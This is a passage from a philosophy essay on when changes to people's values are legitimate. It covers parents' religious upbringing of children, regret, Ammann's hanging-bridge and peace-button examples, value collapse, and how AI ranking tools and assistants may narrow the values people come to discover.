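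Clayton holds that people should set their own ends in life. Following Rawls, he thinks a state should therefore govern by principles that citizens of different faiths can accept. Franklin-Hall (2019), in *What Parents May Teach their Children*, lists three features of the state that Clayton also finds in the family: parents coerce their children, the children didn't choose to join, and the effects last for life. Clayton concludes that a similar restriction applies to parents, though as a moral duty rather than a law.

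One objection is that a toddler has no religious convictions for her parents to override. Clayton answers that she will have convictions later, and can then endorse or reject what her parents did. Parents know that people who think freely end up disagreeing about religion, so they can't predict what their daughter will believe. Since they can also bring her up well without enrolling her in a religion, they have a weighty reason not to do something she may come to reject. Clayton's *Independence for Children* (2025) describes the alternative as an upbringing guided by reasons that children can later accept, whatever religious or ethical values they then hold.

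Parents have to decide before they know what their daughter will think, so the objection to enrolling her in a religion is the risk that she will later reject it. If she grows up grateful for her baptism, her gratitude doesn't show that they were right, because they took the same risk as parents whose daughter resents hers. Clayton also thinks enrolment is wrong even if the parents teach her to think for herself and leave her free to give up the faith, because she should also have decided whether to join. Franklin-Hall mentions another of Clayton's reasons, that rejecting a childhood faith can feel like betraying one's parents, which makes it harder to think clearly about the faith.

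Franklin-Hall replies that parents can't avoid giving a child some starting outlook, and that a supposedly neutral upbringing may strongly incline her towards a liberal one. She might later reject that outlook too. For example, a woman who converts at thirty may wish she had grown up knowing the hymns by heart and believing them. Clayton can answer that at least nobody made her serve an end she now rejects. This is a fair answer about going to church, but it is less convincing about what a child comes to care about, because parents can't avoid influencing that.

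Parents can't simply keep their distance either. *Parents' Rights, Children's Religion* (Swift 2020) argues that children develop self-control and the ability to reason through close attachment to adults who have authority over them. A parent who chose every bedtime story from an official manual would be a poor substitute for such an adult. But children who love and identify with their parents tend to absorb their views, so the relationship that prepares a child to judge for herself also threatens that ability. Swift still agrees with Clayton that parents shouldn't deliberately steer their children's religious views.

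Hohl thinks parents may try to persuade their children, but not to control what they end up believing. Clayton compares enrolment to giving a comatose patient a nose job instead of waiting until the patient wakes up and can decide. Hohl objects that children aren't unconscious while their values form. They start asking why at two or three, and by four or five may be asking about the nature of God. In Hohl's view, parents who want to persuade a child must encourage questions, tell the truth, show respect for other values, not punish disagreement and not demand outward displays of loyalty. They must also make sure that people they don't control have a real influence on her. Hohl accepts that this rules out some familiar practices, such as getting a child to pray before dinner until she is a Christian without knowing it.

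These requirements resemble the three conditions, adjusted to a child's abilities. A child whose parents tell her the truth is less likely to be manipulated, she can resist if she isn't punished for disagreeing, and other adults show her that people live in different ways. But none of this helps a one-year-old. Even Clayton wants parents to give their children a sense of justice, which has to begin long before the children can judge whether justice matters. The conditions therefore can't be necessary for every legitimate change. For young children, it makes more sense to require parents to raise them so that they become able to notice, question and give up what their parents taught them.

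### A change that someone regrets

Endorsement may not be necessary for legitimacy either. Suppose the man who lost his faith through honest argument began by asking a friend why she had stopped believing. They talked on and off for a year. She told him nothing she thought false, and he could have changed the subject at any time. He stopped believing in God and gradually stopped caring about worship. Now he misses the singing and the people, and wishes he had never asked.

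He regrets the result but has no complaint about how his friend treated him, so endorsement can't be necessary for his change to be legitimate. If it were, she would have needed to foresee his regret to know whether she could answer his question.

One could reply that the man does endorse his new outlook in the sense that matters, because he thinks it is correct and would refuse a pill that restored his faith. But that reply isn't available for someone who heard the famine survivor speak, came to care about people far away, and would gladly take a pill to stop caring. Caring makes her miserable and spoils her enjoyment of everything she buys. By Christman's later test she may be alienated from the value, in which case it isn't autonomously hers. Her misery is a reason to help her, but it doesn't make the talk illegitimate, because the survivor told her only the truth and would have welcomed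 her questions.

### The bridge and the button

Someone could agree that the conditions determine which changes are legitimate but still think some illegitimate changes are acceptable. Ammann's reader made this argument with the example of the hanging bridge. Similarly, a man who wants to care less about comfort might sign up for a long sea voyage because the boat can't turn round and he knows he would give up if it could. It is hard to object if he wants this now and would still want it if he knew more.

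Ammann keeps the stricter standard, partly because she fears "much worse fates" if people stop insisting on legitimacy. She doesn't describe these fates, but her example of a button that makes everyone peaceful suggests one. Suppose ten groups each build a button that would permanently change everyone's values. Each group is convinced its change would be an improvement, and nine are right. A rule that lets people press whenever they feel sure would allow the bad change along with the good ones, and afterwards there might be nobody left who could see that it was bad. Ammann's rule gives up nine good changes to prevent one that people could never correct. Whether that is better depends on how bad the tenth change is and how much good the other nine would do.

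If the button would really end war, people, perhaps a great many, will die because nobody pressed it. They could reasonably ask why other people's ability to back out of being peaceful mattered more than their lives. Perhaps pressing it would be illegitimate but justified, much as breaking down a neighbour's door to put out a fire is justified without the neighbour's consent. By calling the change illegitimate, we at least acknowledge that everyone is owed an explanation.

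The bridge is a much easier case because the man on the boat decided for himself to give up his chance of turning back, and he could have stayed ashore. Whoever presses the button makes that decision for billions of people.

### Changes that never happen

The three conditions only identify changes to object to. A world in which nobody's values ever changed would contain no such changes, but it would be a bad world to live in. Ammann argues in a later essay that preventing legitimate change can be harmful. A society that kept people from pursuits like Daniel's would restrict their freedom to shape their own lives. She also borrows John Stuart Mill's argument that because people have often been wrong about what is valuable, they have reason to protect their ability to change their minds.

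Such changes can also be blocked without anyone deliberately prohibiting them. Ammann borrows the idea of value collapse from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. In value collapse, putting a value into a simple, explicit form makes people worse at seeing what that form leaves out. A pupil who values learning pays attention to whatever seems interesting. Once her school sums up her learning in a grade average, she starts paying attention mainly to what raises the average. Grades hardly measure curiosity or wisdom, so she notices these less and has fewer chances to realise that anything is missing. Eventually the average may dominate her decisions. Step counts can narrow people's idea of health in the same way.

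Ammann doesn't think measures such as grades always lead to value collapse, and she accepts that they are useful. Without grades it would be hard to compare a pupil's work in maths with her work in history. Value collapse is still a hard case for the three conditions because it can happen without breaking any of them. The pupil knows that her school grades her, she could decide to care less about her grades, and her teachers aren't tricking her. But she loses the habit of noticing other things she might care about, which she would need to change course.

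Ammann expects AI systems to strengthen the effect. A manager who reads job applications may discover that the firm has been looking for the wrong sort of person. A system that ranks applicants by the firm's existing criteria would apply them more consistently, but nobody would read the applications that might have shown what was wrong with the criteria. Ammann also imagines George, who asks an AI assistant to suggest a new hobby. The assistant can be completely honest and leave him free to ignore its advice, yet still suggest only hobbies that fit the values he already has. He might have come to love bell-ringing, but nothing he has said he likes would lead the assistant to suggest it.
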